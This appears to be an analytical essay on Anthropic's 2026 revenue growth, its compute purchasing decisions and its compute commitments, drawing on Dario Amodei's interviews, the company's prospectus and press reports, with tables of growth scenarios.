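In July 2025 Amodei expected growth to slow, and in December he thought it unwise to assume that the trend would hold. In a February 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he said that one would expect a slowdown, but that Anthropic had added "another few billion" of revenue in January alone. He guessed that the curve "bends somewhat this year" but that growth would stay fast, and said that it can't go on forever because GDP is only so large.

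Anthropic will probably book at least $50 billion of revenue in 2026. Three more years of tenfold growth would bring it to $50 trillion in 2029, which is Patel's rough figure for all human wages in a year. Tenfold growth therefore has to end before then.

### Buying compute under uncertainty

Patel asked why Anthropic did not buy far more compute if Amodei expected a "country of geniuses in a data center" within a year or two. Amodei answered that it takes a year or two to build or reserve a data center, so Anthropic had to decide in early 2026 how much compute it would have at the end of 2027. Its revenue run rate was then about $10 billion. Tenfold annual growth would bring it to $100 billion at the end of 2026 and $1 trillion a year later.

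He then imagined ordering $1 trillion of compute a year for five years to match. If revenue turned out to be $800 billion, he said, no hedge could save the company from bankruptcy. With fivefold growth, revenue would be only $250 billion, and if tenfold growth came a year late, it would be only $100 billion.

The example slightly understates the case for the large order, which would use up all of the company's revenue even if the forecast were perfect. Later in the interview, Amodei gave a more realistic example in which $100 billion of compute supports $150 billion of revenue and half of the compute goes to training. At that ratio, a company that expects $1 trillion of revenue would order $667 billion of compute a year, and one that expects $250 billion would order $167 billion. The table gives revenue minus compute costs for each order, assuming the company can't sell more than its compute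 supports.

| Compute ordered per year | Tenfold growth ($1 trillion of demand) | Fivefold growth ($250 billion) | Threefold growth ($90 billion) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $667 billion | +$333 billion | –$417 billion | –$577 billion |
| $167 billion | +$83 billion | +$83 billion | –$77 billion |

The larger order earns $250 billion more than the smaller one if revenue grows tenfold, and $500 billion less if it grows fivefold. If those were the only two possibilities, the larger order would earn more on average only if the chance of tenfold growth were above two thirds. Even then, placing it would risk the company's survival.

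Amodei said Anthropic had bought enough computing power for "pretty strong upside worlds" but not for tenfold growth. He accused some rivals of not having "written down the spreadsheet". *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution* (Ma, 2026) lists much larger plans at other companies, including capital spending in 2026 of $200 billion by Amazon and up to $185 billion by Alphabet. But Alphabet could survive a spending mistake that would ruin Anthropic, because it made a profit of $132 billion on revenue of $403 billion (Fortune, 2026).

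### The "80-fold" quarter

Within three months Anthropic had too little compute. At its Code with Claude developer conference on May 6, 2026, Amodei said the company had tried to plan for tenfold growth but "saw 80x" (VentureBeat). He called the growth "just crazy" and "too hard to handle" (Fortune, 2026).

In the excerpt published as *Dario Amodei on company growth*, Amodei says that revenue and usage grew 80-fold in the first quarter "if you were to annualize it". This figure extends one quarter's growth over a full year rather than comparing revenue with a year earlier. He explained to Bloomberg's Emily Chang in June, in *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), that revenue had more than tripled in one quarter, and that four triplings in a row multiply it by 3⁴ = 81.

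Anthropic's run rate tripled, from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to over $30 billion in April, but recognized revenue rose less. First-quarter revenue was 2.3 times that of the quarter before, which would compound to 29-fold over a year.

Anthropic booked about $376 million in revenue in the first quarter of 2025, and its revenue a year later was 12.6 times that. Digital Today reported that first-quarter revenue and usage had grown 80-fold "from a year earlier", but for revenue that would put the first quarter of 2025 at $59 million.

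Amodei told Chang that planning for 80-fold growth would have been irrational, because a company that then grew only tenfold would have eight times too much compute. He also said the pace could not last. It would have taken the run rate from $9 billion to $729 billion by December, far above Apple's annual revenue of $416 billion.

Amodei's descriptions of the plan don't quite agree. In February he said Anthropic's purchases would not cover tenfold growth, but in June he said the company had been "planning for a 10x a year growth in compute". Shortly before the June remark, he told Chang that Anthropic might have three or four times as much compute in a year. In June he probably meant that Anthropic had planned for tenfold growth in demand.

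Ordering too little capacity was a fairly cheap mistake, because Anthropic could buy more at short notice. According to *Anthropic's quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO* (Deutscher, 2026), Anthropic normally books capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, and in the third quarter it paid a premium on only about $5 billion of short-notice compute. It also lost whatever sales it had to turn away, but idle data centers on the scale of Amodei's example would have cost hundreds of billions.

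### How much growth has slowed

To grow tenfold in a year, revenue must grow 78% a quarter (10^(1/4) ≈ 1.78) or 21% a month (10^(1/12) ≈ 1.21). Recognized revenue grew 144% in the second quarter of 2026, which compounds to about 36-fold a year, and 47% in the third, which compounds to about 4.6-fold. Cape Fear Advisors point out that the third quarter was the first on record in which Anthropic added fewer dollars of revenue than in the quarter before, $5.4 billion compared with $6.8 billion.

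The run rate gives a better idea of when the slowdown happened. Axios dates the July figure to the end of the month, and Ehsan calculated the September figure.

| Period in 2026 | Run rate | Growth per month | Multiple if sustained for a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January to mid-May | $9 billion to $47 billion | 44% | about 82 |
| Mid-May to end of July | $47 billion to $65 billion | 14% | 4.7 |
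| August and September | $65 billion to $71 billion | 4.5% | 1.7 |
| October | $71 billion to $81 billion | 14% | 4.8 |

The 80-fold pace lasted until about the middle of May. Growth then fell below the 21% a month that a tenfold year requires, and it has stayed below in every period since. Growth clearly recovered in October, but an annual rate based on one month is sensitive to small errors. If the September run rate was really $72 billion, October's growth compounds to 4.1-fold a year instead of 4.8-fold. From mid-May to the end of October, the run rate grew about 3.3-fold a year, which is probably a better guide to current growth than October alone.

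Even so, 2026 will very likely be a tenfold year, because so much of the growth came early. The run rate grew ninefold in ten months and needs to rise only another 11% by the end of December to reach $90 billion. Recognized revenue was $33.2 billion in the first nine months, according to ABC News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). If fourth-quarter revenue equals the third quarter's, the year's total will be about $50 billion, eleven times the 2025 total. Fourth-quarter revenue would have to fall by about 25% for 2026 to miss tenfold growth.

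The annual figures will make the tenfold trend look unbroken, even though growth has been well below that pace since May.

### Flexible customers and fixed bills

In its prospectus, Anthropic says it expects its revenue growth rate "to decline over time and to fluctuate from period to period" (quoted in Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). According to Ehsan, it also warns that run-rate growth will slow, possibly sharply. The contracts Anthropic describes in the prospectus are more informative than these warnings, because companies routinely list even unlikely risks and a slowdown is close to certain after 13-fold growth anyway.

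Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from usage fees, and many customers can leave with little or no notice. At the end of June 2026, the company had about $10.8 billion of contracted sales still to deliver, less than one quarter's revenue. It has been offering businesses lower prices in return for multi-year contracts with minimum spending, which makes its revenue more secure but reduces what it earns per unit of use.

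Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) reports that companies are pushing back on AI costs and argues that Anthropic is more exposed to this than other labs because it depends more on business customers. Better rival models could also slow growth. Deutscher reports that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, released in October, beats Claude Opus 5.5 on several benchmarks.

Spending on compute is much harder to cut. Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute and related infrastructure, came to $895.4 billion in the first amendment to the prospectus and $900.9 billion in the second. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) reports that some of the agreements require payment even for capacity Anthropic doesn't use.

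Anthropic's compute commitments are large relative to its October run rate of $81 billion, but the payments run until 2045. About $70.7 billion falls due in the year to September 2027, and a total of $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. That leaves an average of about $117 billion a year from October 2027 to December 2030. If Anthropic kept earning $1.72 in revenue per dollar of compute, as in the third quarter of 2026, spending $117 billion on compute would bring in about $200 billion. That is 2.5 times the October run rate, so the commitments require far less than tenfold growth.

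Anthropic might even get through to 2030 with no growth. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) gives total operating costs of $17.5 billion for that quarter. Excluding compute and $2 billion of donation charges, the remaining costs come to about $23 billion a year. If these stayed level and revenue stayed at $81 billion, Anthropic would fall short by about $13 billion in the first year and $59 billion a year after that, for a total of roughly $205 billion by the end of 2030.

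Anthropic had $146.6 billion of cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. It raised about $81 billion more when it listed its shares on November 19, according to Stan (2026), *Anthropic shares close 17% above their IPO price*. Together these would just cover the shortfall, but almost $450 billion of commitments would still be to come. If revenue fell by a quarter and stayed there, the money would run out in early 2030. These calculations assume that Anthropic signs no more contracts, but Mowshowitz expects it to need more compute than it has ordered.

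### Two paths for the next year

In an analysis published on October 29, Cape Fear Advisors put Anthropic's revenue next year at either about $82 billion or at least $193 billion, depending on whether growth keeps slowing. The higher figure is the total for the next four quarters if revenue keeps growing 47% a quarter, as it did in the third quarter. The lower figure assumes that quarterly growth, which fell by about two thirds in the third quarter, from 144% to 47%, keeps falling by two thirds each quarter.

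| Quarter | Growth stays at 47% | Growth keeps falling by two thirds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Oct–Dec 2026 | $24.8 billion | $19.5 billion |
| Jan–Mar 2027 | $36.4 billion | $20.4 billion |
| Apr–Jun 2027 | $53.4 billion | $20.8 billion |
| Jul–Sep 2027 | $78.3 billion | $20.9 billion |
| Total | $193 billion | $82 billion |

Cape Fear Advisors argues that six quarters of history are too few to tell which path is right. But the October run rate, which Anthropic published twelve days after the firm's analysis, makes the lower path look too pessimistic. A run rate of $81 billion is $20.3 billion a quarter, so revenue would have to almost stop growing from October on for the lower path to be right.

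The upper path looks slightly too optimistic for the current quarter. If the run rate rose another 14% in each of November and December, fourth-quarter revenue would be about $23 billion. Cape Fear's other growth rates give more than $193 billion, but tenfold growth in 2027 would require about $500 billion.

### Demand and the supply of compute

Before the October figure came out, Mowshowitz expected growth to pick up in the fourth quarter. He attributed the slower growth to unpopular models, a strong rival, a possible seasonal dip and data retention issues with Anthropic's Fable model, all of which could be temporary. The October figure fits his prediction, but it doesn't show whether the recovery is seasonal or lasting, and Anthropic has published no later run rate.

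A shortage of compute may also have held sales back. Anthropic was paying extra for capacity in the same quarter its growth slowed, which would be odd if customers were simply losing interest. But some of that capacity may have gone to training, so the extra spending is weak evidence about demand.

The supply of compute makes tenfold growth in 2027 very unlikely, whatever happens to demand. In the February interview, Amodei estimated that the whole industry would build 10 to 15 gigawatts of capacity in 2026 and 30 to 40 in 2027, at a cost of $10 billion to $15 billion a year for each gigawatt. If Anthropic ends 2026 with a run rate of $90 billion, tenfold growth would bring it to $900 billion by the end of 2027. At $1.72 of revenue per dollar of compute, Anthropic would need about $520 billion of compute a year. That is 35 to 52 gigawatts, which roughly equals or exceeds what Amodei expected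 the whole industry to build in 2027.

Anthropic would need less compute if it earned more from each dollar spent on it, as it did in 2025, when revenue grew almost twelvefold while compute tripled. But tripling compute spending again, from the third-quarter level, would bring it to only about $118 billion a year. To reach $900 billion in revenue, Anthropic would then have to earn about $7.60 per dollar of compute, compared with $1.50 in Amodei's example and $2.08 in its best quarter so far.
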